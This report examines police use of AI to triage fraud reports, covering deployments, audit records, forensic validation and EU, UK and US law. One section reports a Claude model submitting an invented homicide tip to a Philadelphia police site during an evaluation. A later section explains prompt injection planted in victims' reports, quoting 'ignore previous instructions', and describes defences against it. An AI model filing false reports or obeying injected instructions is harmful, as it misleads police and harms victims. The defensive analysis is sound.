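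*New disruption unit launched in crackdown on fraud* describes UK government plans to support police use of AI to spot emerging fraud patterns and stop suspicious bank transfers faster, along with chatbots that gather intelligence by keeping fraudsters talking. Labelling errors usually matter less when looking for a pattern across thousands of reports than when handling one victim's report, because a few wrong labels rarely hide a trend.

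A British system sorts phone calls from the public with less human involvement. Baldock (2026), in *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls*, describes software that assesses calls to the police's 101 number and redirects those meant for other bodies, such as local councils, without connecting them to a call handler. The service was being introduced in August 2026 after a pilot. Baldock does not state the type of model. About 4 million of the 20 million calls a year are meant for other bodies, and the Home Office expects savings of up to £8.5 million a year.

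The published examples from the pilot are calls the software correctly removed, such as a report of a missing umbrella and a request for a lift. A useful test would count the calls the software wrongly removed. If it redirected 1% of the 16 million calls that belong with the police, 160,000 callers a year would not speak to anyone who could correct the mistake.

### Canada's two projects

Code for Canada's prototype for suggesting fraud types drew on a database of over 350,000 reports from five years. The team created a list of categories from victims' incident statements, then showed staff how a model might suggest the right one. Staff would still assess each report. Code for Canada does not name the type of model or give any test results, so the project is better evidence of what staff needed than of how well a model would work.

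Past reports already have categories, but many have not been processed by staff and have only the category the victim chose. A model trained on the whole database would therefore learn the victims' mistakes. Training only on processed reports avoids this, but they may differ from the unprocessed ones, so the centre would need to label a random sample of unprocessed reports to check whether they do.

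*Federal government eyes AI to fight ‘tsunami’ of fraud cases* (Vescera, 2026) reports that the federal government is considering more ambitious tools, which police forces nationwide might use to spot victims who could harm themselves after a fraud. The bookkeeper would be the kind of victim they need to find. There is a strong case for accepting many false alarms, because a missed victim might die, while an unnecessary flag might only lead to an awkward phone call.

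The old database is much less help here because it records the type of fraud, not whether the victim was in danger. Someone would have to reread the narratives. If 1% of them contained signs of risk, reading 5,000 would produce about 50 examples, and the centre would have to keep some of those back for testing. Staff could find more by searching for explicit mentions of distress, but the model would then learn mainly from victims who had stated it plainly.

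### India, Singapore and the United States

India's National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal takes complaints, and a linked helpline tries to stop stolen money while it is still moving between accounts. In 2024, the government's IndiaAI programme and the centre that runs the portal held a competition to build language-processing tools that would sort complaints into categories. The competition shows that the centre wanted such tools, but a competition entry needs much more development to become a working system.

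In December 2025, the state of Maharashtra announced that it would expand MahaCrimeOS AI from 23 police stations to all 1,100 in the state. The assistant, which uses language models through Microsoft's cloud service, extracts information from complaints and helps officers plan their investigations. It does not solve the problem of reports that nobody opens, because it helps only once an officer is already working on the case.

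Singapore's police have worked with banks to send automatic text messages to people who appear to be in the middle of a scam. The messages are sent using robotic process automation, software that repeats routine steps, which does not need a language model. CNA's *Scammers are using AI to commit crimes at speed* (2026) covers the force's new Cyber Command, where a specialist describes how hackers use AI to write malicious code and find weaknesses, but this does not show how the police sort victims' reports.

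US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. The Justice Department's 2023 inventory includes an FBI tool that scores tips from the public so that staff read those with the highest scores first. The entry refers to "AI algorithms" and does not identify a language model. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory includes a Palantir tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement that uses language models to summarise tips and translate those written in other languages. Neither entry is evidence that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center uses a language model to sort fraud complaints.

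| System | Task | Status | Type of model | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report Fraud, UK | Compare reports and find patterns | In use | Foundry platform; no language model established | Analysts assess reports and pass on cases |
| 101 calls, UK | Redirect calls meant for other bodies | Being introduced in August 2026 | "AI", type not stated | No call handler for redirected calls |
| Fraud types, Canada | Suggest the right category | Prototype, followed by RCMP development | "AI model", type not stated | Staff assess the report |
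| MahaCrimeOS AI, Maharashtra | Extract facts and assist investigations | In use, with expansion announced in December 2025 | Language models | Officers investigate |
| FBI tips, US | Rank tips by urgency | Listed in 2023 | Scoring algorithm; no language model established | Staff read the highest scores first |
| Immigration tips, US | Summarise and translate tips | Listed for 2025 | Language models | Investigators decide what to do |

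The two systems documented as using a language model use it to extract, summarise or translate text. An investigator can check this output against the original text more easily than they can check a rank, although a summary can still leave out an important sentence.

### How the Dutch police use rules and questions

The Dutch police chose a different design for online trade fraud, where a buyer pays for something that never arrives. Researchers at Utrecht University and the police developed a system that extracts facts from the victim's account, applies explicit rules to them and asks for any missing facts. It then recommends whether the victim should file a report.

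The narrow subject makes this possible. Under Dutch criminal law, failing to deliver is not enough for fraud, because the seller must also have deceived the buyer, for example with a false name. A much simplified set of rules might look like this:

paid ∧ not delivered ⇒ loss

false name ⇒ deception

genuine tracking code ⇒ no deception

loss ∧ deception ⇒ suspected fraud

The symbol ∧ means "and". The arrow means the facts on the left are normally a good reason for the conclusion on the right, though not proof. A chain of such steps is an *argument*, and one argument can attack another. For example, if a seller used a false name but also sent a genuine tracking code, the second and third rules support opposite conclusions, and the people who wrote the rules must decide which argument is stronger.

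In an invented case, a student pays €240 for a used phone and writes that it never came and that the seller has blocked him. The software extracts two facts, that he paid and that the phone was not delivered. These show a loss but not deception, so the software asks whether the name on the seller's bank account matched the name in the advertisement and whether he received a tracking code. He answers no to both. Under the rules, this supports a finding of suspected fraud, and the software recommends filing a report.

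The system also needs to stop asking questions once its conclusion is *stable*, the developers' term for a conclusion that no further information could change. For example, if the student had written that the phone arrived with a scratched screen, the first rule could not apply, and no answer to the other questions could lead to suspected fraud. Checking every possibility is slow, because n unanswered yes-or-no questions have 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, or just over a million for 20 questions. The developers therefore use a faster approximation. It never treats an unstable conclusion as stable, but it sometimes misses a stable one, so the worst result is an unnecessary question.

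This approach would have helped the bookkeeper with one part of her report, the suspect's bank details. A system that checks for missing facts could have detected the empty box and prompted her for the account number while she was still at her computer.

The system's explanation also consists of the facts and rules that produced its recommendation. In the student's case, the explanation can be that he paid, received nothing and dealt with someone using a false name, so the system recommends a report. If he thinks a rule is unfair, he can dispute that rule. A language model may give the same explanation, but the student has no assurance that those reasons produced its recommendation.

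The software can still make errors when it extracts the facts. If it misreads "I was about to pay the second half" as a completed payment, the rules will be applied correctly to a false fact. An easy remedy is to show the victim the extracted facts before applying the rules, since the victim knows best whether they are right.

Rules also fail when an offender does something the rule writers did not expect. A box containing a brick still counts as a delivery, so the simplified rules above would result in advice not to report it until someone added an exception. The bookkeeper's case would need a separate set of rules, because nobody promised to deliver anything to her. Rules about payment and delivery would also miss her remark that she no longer saw much point in anything.

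A centre could use a language model to extract the facts from a report and use rules to draw the conclusion. This would probably handle long, misspelt narratives better than older extraction software, while still letting people check how the rules led to the decision. However, someone with legal and policing knowledge would have to maintain the rules for every type of fraud. That seems manageable for fraud involving web shops and marketplace sales, which follows a few familiar patterns, but much harder for the full range of reports that a national centre receives.

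### A false homicide tip in Philadelphia

All of these systems depend on what people or machines type into the form. On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything harmful, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

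The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. But according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The model had also left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not have replied.

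The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned about it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records. Anthropic had discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after it happened. The police say the company told them on October 7, while Anthropic says it was October 8. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

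Anthropic says the model appears to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible given the task, but the tip could have wasted a detective's time either way. The company has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It also says that new safeguards blocked every case in its report in tests. Police forces can't rely on such measures alone, because people also send them text produced with many other models.

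The spam filter caught this tip, but officials did not explain why, and one success is little evidence of how many others it would catch. The empty contact fields may have triggered it. Genuine witnesses to a murder may also leave those fields empty because they are afraid, so a filter that relied on empty fields would reject real tips too. The department could find out whether this happens only by having someone read a random sample of what the filter rejects.

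### Coached and machine-written reports

A false report is easier to recognise when it is vague, but someone who knows what a reporting centre looks for can write a much more convincing one. If mentioning "a payment due within seven days" moves a report up the queue, people will learn to mention it, whether from an online guide, a paid adviser or a friend whose own report went unread.

A coached report can still be true. A victim support worker who told the bookkeeper to state her account number and describe her distress plainly would make her report more accurate and useful. Problems arise when people exaggerate, or when so many reports contain the same phrase that it no longer separates urgent cases from the rest. Keeping the codebook secret would be a poor solution, because honest victims also need to know what to include, and secrecy would most hurt those with the least help.

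Machine-written text raises a similar problem. A victim who struggles with written English may ask a chatbot to turn her notes into a clear account, and that account can be entirely true. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would therefore not show whether the reported events happened.

Large numbers of false reports also delay staff in reaching real victims. In the earlier example, a centre's model flagged 670 of 10,000 reports in a month, including 180 urgent ones. Suppose someone uses a language model to submit another 1,000 invented reports, each mentioning an imminent payment, and the centre's model flags 900 of them. Staff now have 1,570 flagged reports, and precision falls from 27% to 11%. If they have time to read only 700, in random order, they will reach about 80 of the 180 urgent ones, even though the model's recall is still 90%.

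An attacker could also use false reports against a particular person. Software that links reports by bank account would group 300 invented complaints about a business rival's account in much the same way as 300 real ones. A centre that asked a bank to freeze the account based only on the number of complaints would be helping the attacker.

### Checking facts and finding duplicates

The best protection against false reports is to check them against facts outside the narrative. A bank can confirm whether 300 customers paid the account, however convincing the report is. Cryptocurrency payments often leave a public record that an analyst can look up, and shops that sell gift cards can check whether someone bought or used a particular card.

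Software can do some checks without outside help. An international bank account number contains two check digits, which software can recalculate to catch most typing mistakes. Passing this check shows only that the number is well formed, not that the account exists or that anyone paid money into it. Software can also compare a report with information the police already hold. Comparing the Philadelphia tip with the web page would have exposed it, because the tip mentioned a description that the page did not contain.

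When a report fails a check, it should stay open while someone asks a follow-up question. Distressed victims mistype numbers and confuse dates, and someone who handed over cash may have no record of it. If software treated every unverified report as false, it would repeat Action Fraud's mistake of giving the least attention to people who could not complete the form.

Duplicate detection can reveal mass submissions. One common method splits each narrative into overlapping runs of three words and calculates

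similarity = runs found in both narratives / distinct runs found in either

The sentences "he told me to send the money by Friday" and "he told me to send the cash by Friday" each have seven runs of three words, and they share four. Together they have ten distinct runs, so their similarity is 4/10, or 0.40. Changing one word lowers the similarity a lot in such a short sentence but much less in a full page, so the method works well on copied narratives with a few altered names or amounts.

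Matching exact words works badly if a language model rewrites every copy of a false report from scratch. Software can instead compare meanings, much as BERTScore does. But genuine victims of one scam also tell similar stories, especially if the offenders worked from a script, so a method that groups rewritten fakes will group real reports too. Details of the submission, such as its time and internet address, can help separate the two. Three hundred reports that arrive within ten minutes from one internet address are more suspicious than 300 spread over four months, though a call centre or charity may submit many real reports from a single address.

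For this reason, a centre should group similar reports and leave them in the system. An analyst can read a few from each group and ask the bank about the payments. If the reports are genuine, the group is a valuable lead that analysts might have missed by reading the reports one at a time. If they are false, the analyst can set aside hundreds at once.

### Text addressed to the model

Some text is meant to influence the software directly. For example, an offender could add a line to his messages telling any automated system to classify the matter as a civil dispute. A victim who pastes the whole conversation into her report would then submit that instruction too, probably without noticing it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

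An instruction planted in a report can work because a language model receives the centre's instructions and the victim's narrative as one sequence of text. The centre can mark where the narrative begins and ends, and tell the model to treat everything between the markers as data to label, never as instructions. This helps, but the model follows this rule only because of its training, and it may still obey a well-written instruction between the markers. A keyword search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" catches clumsy attempts but misses reworded ones.

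Limiting what the model can do is more dependable. If ordinary software accepts only labels from a fixed list, an injected instruction cannot make the model send an email, search another victim's records or delete a case. The instruction can still cause a wrong label, which is serious if the label closes the report automatically. A model that reads text from strangers should therefore not be able to close a report without a further check.

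A centre can also compare the language model's label with one from a different kind of system. A classifier based on word counts can't follow an instruction, although the added words may shift its score slightly. If it rates a report as very likely to be investment fraud while the language model labels it a civil dispute, a person should read the report. When a passage looks suspicious, staff can remove it and run the model again in a fresh session. If the label changes, that is a good reason to investigate. Staff should still keep the passage in the stored report, because a message an offender wrote to mislead the police is itself evidence.

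## Records, forensic standards and use in court

To be able to explain later how it handled a victim's report, the centre needs to keep the report and record what it did with it at the time. Two years after the centre closes a report, the victim may complain, or a detective who has arrested someone may find the report in the database and ask why nobody acted. By then, the staff may have left and the supplier may have replaced the model several times.

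### A record of one closed report

Suppose a centre closed the bookkeeper's report the morning after she sent it, and the centre's model applies 20 labels in a fixed order, with "victim at risk" last.

| Item | Invented entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 900 words, received 2 March, 21:14 | What she told the police, and whether anyone changed it later |
| Text given to the model | All 900 words | Whether software removed or cut off an important sentence |
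| Model and adapter | Base model file and adapter 7 | Whether the same model gives the same label again |
| Prompt and codebook | Prompt 12, codebook 4.1 | Which definition of "victim at risk" applied that day |
| Settings | Temperature 0.1, limit of 1,024 tokens | How much the answer could vary, and whether it could be cut short |
| Raw output | Stops partway through label 18 | What the model actually wrote |
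| Parsing result | 17 labels read, three recorded as "no" | Whether software turned the answer into labels correctly |
| Labels | "Investment fraud"; not "victim at risk" | What the reviewer saw |
| Rationale | "The victim sent savings to a trading site" | Whether the narrative supports the stated reason |
| Reviewer's action | Opened 10:02:10, closed 10:02:31, no changes | Who made the decision, and whether they could have read the report |

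The raw output shows that the model reached its limit before it got to "victim at risk". The software then filled in "no", and the reviewer closed the report after 21 seconds, although most people take three or four minutes to read 900 words.

The stored rationale would not have revealed any of this. It gives a good reason for "investment fraud", a correct label, and there is no rationale for "victim at risk" because the model never answered that question. Even a faithful rationale describes only how the model chose a label. It cannot show that software shortened the narrative, that the codebook was out of date or that a reviewer clicked too quickly.

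The centre also needs a way to show that nobody has altered the record. It can store a *hash* of each file, a short string that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash. The centre should keep the hashes where the staff who handle reports cannot edit them.

The records would take up little storage space. At a generous 20 kilobytes per report, 10,000 reports a month would need about 200 megabytes. Each version of an adapter like BEACON's, with 67 million numbers at two bytes each, would add only 134 megabytes.

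### When software cannot read the answer

The automatic "no" in this example follows the published design of *BEACON*. If the program that reads *BEACON*'s text output finds no readable entry for a label, it records "no" with the reason "Parsing Failed". If it finds an entry but the answer is something like "possibly", it also records "no", but without a warning.

The search pattern printed in the paper can also cause the opposite error. For each label, it captures everything between "Present:" and the next "Reason:". Suppose the model answers "No" for Escalation but leaves out the reason line, then answers "Yes" for Defense Evasion. The captured text runs into the next label and contains both "No" and "Yes". Because the program looks for "yes" first, it records Escalation as present and gives it the reason for Defense Evasion.

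The developers do not report how many answers their program failed to read, so readers cannot tell how much these failures affected the published scores. They could have affected the comparison with the original Mistral model, which had not been trained on the answer format, because some of its missed labels may have been unreadable answers. The developers were more careful when they generated their training stories, discarding malformed outputs and trying again.

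Relins and colleagues handled the problem better in their Boston study. When their program could not read an answer, they sent the model up to three follow-up messages, and marked the answer as missing if it was still unreadable. A centre can count missing answers and pass those reports to a person, but not if the software has recorded them as "no".

A retry can also change the label, because the follow-up message told the model to classify the log in the required format, not to reformat its previous answer. The record should therefore include every attempt.

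If 1% of a centre's 10,000 monthly reports produced unreadable answers, staff would have 100 more reports to read. If 2% of all reports are urgent, about two of those 100 would be. More of them could be urgent if long, distressed narratives are more likely to produce answers that exceed the limit.

### Conflicting settings

An auditor also needs to know which settings the model used. The BEACON paper gives a temperature of 0.1 for evaluation and 0.01 for production in one place, but its description of the experiment gives 0.01 for evaluation.

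*Temperature* controls how often a model chooses a less likely word. The model gives each possible word a score z, and the probability of word i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all possible words. Suppose only "Yes" and "No" are possible, and "Yes" scores 0.1 higher. At a temperature of 1, the model would choose "Yes" 52% of the time. At 0.1 it would choose "Yes" 73% of the time, and at 0.01 it would choose "No" only about once in 22,000 runs. The two published settings would give the same answer for most labels, but could differ on close calls like this one.

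The developers also give a limit of 1,024 new tokens for the experiment, but their table of settings lists 1,536, apparently for the same limit. An answer that averaged 60 tokens for each of the 20 labels would fit within the higher limit, but the lower one would cut it off after 17 labels, and the program would record the last three as "no".

There are also two descriptions of how BEACON picks a narrative's main stage. In one, it favours the earliest positive label whose explanation closely matches the narrative's wording, while in the other it chooses the most "semantically dominant" label. The discrepancy does not affect the published scores, but an officer might well read the main stage first.

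None of these conflicts shows that the results are wrong, and the developers' code may resolve them. But a centre's software should save the actual settings with each answer, so that nobody has to reconstruct them from a written description. The developers say that any real deployment needs audit logs.

### Reruns and model updates

Rerunning a model on the same report can produce a different answer, even with the same recorded settings. At any temperature above zero, the software normally chooses words partly at random. Saving the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes the choices repeatable on the same equipment.

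Small rounding differences can change a language model's answer even without random choices. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of addition can matter. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, but adding the two 0.4s first would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics cards may add numbers in a different order depending on the hardware and on how many reports they process together. This can change a word when two options are almost tied, which can then change the words that follow, because each word depends on the earlier ones.

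An auditor should therefore rerun the model many times and count how often each label appears. If the bookkeeper's report gets "victim at risk" in 29 of 30 runs with a higher token limit, the lower limit almost certainly caused the original "no".

Reproducing an earlier result requires access to the same model, which a commercial supplier may have withdrawn or replaced under the same product name. Running the new model on an old report shows only how the centre would sort it now. If the old model is gone, its raw output is the best remaining evidence of the original result. A centre that stores its own model weights must also keep the software needed to run them.

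Before accepting an update, a centre can run the old and new versions of the model on a fixed set of, say, 400 reports with known labels. Accuracy can stay the same even if the new version corrects ten old errors and introduces ten new ones, so staff should read every report whose label changed, especially those where the new version no longer flags a victim at risk.

### Draft One and the missing drafts

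The best-known dispute about such records concerns Draft One, a product from the police technology company Axon. It uses a language model to draft a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera, and the officer then edits and approves the draft.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reviewed public records from police agencies that use Axon's Draft One. Its investigation, republished by Techdirt as *Axon’s Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025), concluded that the product seems deliberately designed to avoid audits. The main problem was that Draft One did not keep the model's original draft, so once an officer had finished editing, nobody could establish which sentences the model had written.

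An Axon product manager said the company chose not to store report drafts because doing so would create more disclosure work for police and prosecutors. Axon also says officers remain responsible for reviewing and approving their reports.

The original recording can show whether a report is accurate, but not whether the officer or the software introduced an error. If an officer blamed the software for a false statement in court, the missing draft would be the most direct way to check.

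California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. The officer must sign the report to confirm having reviewed it. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, and must record who used the AI and which video or audio it drew on. Draft One's original design could not meet these requirements.

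The law covers police reports written with AI, so it probably does not apply to triage labels, but its reasoning does. If a reviewer changes "civil dispute" to "investment fraud" and the software overwrites the first label, the centre loses its evidence of the model's error and the reviewer's correction. Storing both labels avoids this and takes almost no space.

Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) warns in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a company selling report-writing software may also sell other police technology, and would then have an interest in how reports describe its products. Stanley describes a risk created by the companies' incentives, not documented misconduct. A triage supplier similarly has an interest in how many of its model's errors are discovered, so the police should hold the full record themselves.

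### How a lead becomes evidence

A triage label is first used to order a queue, but it can end up in a case file. Suppose a model labels 12 reports "investment fraud", and software links them because they mention the same bank account. A detective then receives a file headed "12 linked investment frauds". The heading looks like an established fact, but perhaps nobody has read all 12 narratives.

The detective then applies for a warrant to search the account holder's home and writes that "analysis identified 12 victims". If three of the reports describe late deliveries from a web shop, the application overstates the number of victims. In England and Wales, an officer who applies for a search warrant must tell the court about facts that weaken the application. The officer can't do this without knowing that a model produced the labels and how often it is wrong.

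At trial, an analyst might use labels such as BEACON's to testify that the reports describe the same method. Or an officer with no knowledge of the software might tell the jury its output. The label may then be part of the case against a named person, which is a very different use from deciding which report to read first.

In many cases, the prosecution will not need the fraud label. Bank records can prove the payments, and victims can testify about what happened. This evidence also bears on who committed the crime, which even a perfectly accurate label does not.

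### Forensic validation

If the prosecution does rely on the label, it needs evidence that the method is suitable for that purpose. *Validation* means testing a method for a defined use before anyone relies on it. The tester first states the question the method should answer and how much error is acceptable, then tests the method on material similar to that in real cases and records its limits. A significant change, such as a new model version, calls for more testing.

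ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, covers the whole process in five parts: vocabulary, recovering and storing items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's Code of Practice has had legal force since October 2023. It requires validation for the forensic activities it covers, and courts may consider a failure to follow it.

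Sorting victims' reports is not clearly one of those activities, and full forensic validation would be excessive for a model that only orders a queue. That changes if an expert uses the model's output to support a conclusion in court. For example, testing BEACON on rewritten news stories would not validate it for linking real complaints to the same group of offenders.

Interpretation matters as much as accuracy. Forensic scientists often express the strength of a finding as a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the finding is under two competing explanations. In the earlier example, the model flagged 90% of urgent reports and 5% of the others, so the ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18. The ratio updates the odds as follows:

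odds after the flag = likelihood ratio × odds before the flag

If 2% of reports are urgent, the odds that a report is urgent are 2 to 98 before it is flagged. A flag is 18 times as likely for an urgent report as for a non-urgent one, so it raises the odds to 36 to 98, a probability of 27%. A witness could truthfully cite the 18-fold difference, and a jury might wrongly conclude from it that the flag is almost certainly right.

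### Disclosure to the defence

A defendant can challenge a label only after learning that it exists. In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence, and police must record and keep relevant material. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to hand over evidence favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment.

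The triage record could contain such evidence, for example that the model first labelled a key report "civil dispute" or that a reviewer doubted that two reports were connected. A log of frequent parsing failures could also help the defence challenge the labels.

Unread reports are a harder problem. Suppose 300 reports mention the suspect's account and the model flags 280 of them. One of the other 20 says someone else had taken over the account. If staff read only the flagged reports, the prosecution may never learn that it holds this evidence. Once there is a suspect, someone should find and read every report that mentions the account, however the model labelled it.

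English courts have traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A defendant without access to error logs may have no way to challenge that presumption. The danger became clear after the Post Office used records from its faulty Horizon accounting system to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches.

Axon's argument about disclosure work is partly justified, since prosecutors already struggle with large volumes of digital material. But deleting drafts removes evidence that could support the prosecution, such as proof that an officer corrected the model's mistakes. A centre can reduce disclosure work by storing each record in a standard format that lawyers can search.

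### The proposed federal Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it does not clearly cover a witness who only operates the software.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a gap in evidence law, where no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

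Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first version for comment in August 2025. Furman (2026), the committee's chair, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and that commenters disagreed about whether the rule should always require an expert.

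The committee's revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. The side using the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The draft note that accompanies the rule warns about using a system for purposes its makers did not intend, which would include using a triage label as proof. Courts would also consider whether anyone had tested the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should usually reject it. An expert could overcome this by showing a low error rate in validation studies, but a fluent rationale written by the model would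 not be enough.

The argument for delaying the new rule is that the problem may be small. Williams (2026) reports in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Justice Department believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts are already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

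Some critics feared that the rule would encourage this practice by setting out how to do it. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Her reply is convincing on this point, because a rule that demands proof of reliability is stricter than having no clear rule.

Bellin looks instead to the law of hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. The committee thinks hearsay rules probably do not apply, because their usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

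Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May 2026 not to move it forward yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the earliest it could take effect was more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bellin says the proposal did not survive public comment, while Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it.

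### When a label is only a lead

Many police would say that these standards are irrelevant because a triage label is only a lead. Detectives routinely act on anonymous tips without first proving that the caller is reliable. If a label leads them to bank records and witnesses, the court can judge that evidence and ignore the label. This is a good argument against requiring courtroom standards for every sorting decision.

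Later evidence can be used to check the model's links only if it is independent of the model. If an analyst confirms a link between two reports after seeing that the model made it, the analyst's opinion may partly repeat the model's output. The centre can reduce this risk by having someone compare the narratives without seeing the model's labels.

The argument also fails when police use the label itself to justify a search or ask a bank to freeze an account. Those steps can harm an innocent person long before any trial. Rule 707 would not prevent this even if adopted, because the federal evidence rules generally do not apply to warrant applications.

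Scrutiny in court does not protect a victim whose report the centre closes, because the label never reaches a court. In the bookkeeper's case, the cut-off answer in the centre's records may be the only evidence that the software never assessed whether she was at risk.

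## Laws and official guidance on police use

No law in the EU, the UK, the United States or Canada specifically forbids police from using a language model to rank fraud reports. Closing a report without human involvement is harder to justify. EU law prohibits this if it significantly affects the victim, unless other legislation authorises it. UK law has been less strict since February 2026, and the main US and Canadian rules bind only federal bodies. Most of these rules protect suspects or people who apply for public services, so a victim whose report ranks low often has little protection.

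### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that list is exhaustive.

Five entries concern law enforcement: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing someone's risk of offending, and profiling people during an investigation. A separate entry covers systems that classify emergency calls or decide the order in which police, firefighters and ambulances respond to them.

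None of these entries mentions sorting crime reports. In *Law Enforcement* and *Essential Services*, the European Commission gives draft examples for each entry, and none concerns victims' fraud reports. The table shows how the entries would probably apply.

| What the model does | Nearest entry | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Names the fraud type | None | No |
| Extracts account numbers and dates | None | No |
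| Links reports by method or account | Profiling | No, unless it assesses the people behind the accounts |
| Predicts that a victim will pay again | Risk of becoming a victim | Yes |
| Decides which victims officers visit first | Emergency calls | Yes, if the visits are an emergency response |
| Judges whether a victim's account is credible | Reliability of evidence | Yes, if the account is evidence in an investigation |
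| Ranks reports by the chance of solving them | None | No |

Linking reports is a borderline case. The Commission's examples place software that links crime reports by place, method and descriptions of victims outside the profiling entry, and *BEACON*'s developers intend a much similar use. Software that looks for suspicious payments is also outside the entry, but it becomes high-risk if it uses names and account numbers to assess individuals. A centre could therefore probably group 300 reports that mention one account, but having the model rate the account holder as a likely offender would be high-risk.

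Models that flag danger to the victim are even harder to classify. Suppose the bookkeeper had reported to a police force in the EU. A model that predicts whether she will pay the release fee on Friday assesses her risk of becoming a victim again, which fits the first law-enforcement entry. That entry does not cover a model that checks for signs of suicidal thoughts, because suicide is not an offence that someone else commits against her. But if the flag determines how quickly officers visit her, the emergency entry may apply. The European Commission counts a chatbot as high-risk if it sorts messages to emergency mental health services by urgency, so the emergency entry is not limited to phone calls.

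Ranking reports for investigation is not listed, although the Commission treats ranking as high-risk in other public services. Its examples include a system that ranks applications for unemployment support when staff are short, because the order affects whether and when people get help. Ranking fraud reports has similar effects on victims.

### The exception for narrow and preparatory tasks

The European Commission explains that whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to do, and that human involvement does not change that purpose. A police force therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer, and the rules themselves require human oversight.

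The Act makes an exception for systems that fall within an entry but pose no significant risk. The exception covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparation for an assessment. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that indexes and tags financial documents before someone evaluates them as evidence. A tool that extracts account numbers from victims' reports is similar, so it could probably qualify for the exception if it fell within an entry.

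The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of someone such as their health, finances or behaviour. The European Commission considers it profiling when software reads victims' statements and police reports to assess the risk of domestic violence. A model that reads a fraud narrative to judge how vulnerable the victim is would do much the same.

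The European Commission would assess several components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, so splitting the software into parts does not avoid a high-risk classification. Suppose a centre uses one model to label reports by fraud type, which is not high-risk, and adds a second to predict which victims will pay again. If a program combines the two outputs into one queue, the whole system is probably high-risk.

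This gives centres a reason to leave out the victim-risk label, because they can reduce their paperwork by doing so, even though missing a victim in danger does more harm than naming the wrong type of fraud. The extra duties are still reasonable for such a label, but the Act would be more consistent if it also covered ranking reports for investigation.

### Duties before and during use

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A police force that builds its own model is usually both.

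A high-risk system must record events automatically, and the deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Six months would be too short if the bookkeeper complained a year later, so a centre should keep them longer. The Act also does not list everything needed to reconstruct a label, such as the codebook version or the shortened text the model received.

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The system's design must let them override its output and help them stay aware of automation bias. These duties are sensible, but the experiments on reviewers suggest that people who know about automation bias may still miss errors. A force could formally meet these duties without measuring how many wrong labels its staff correct.

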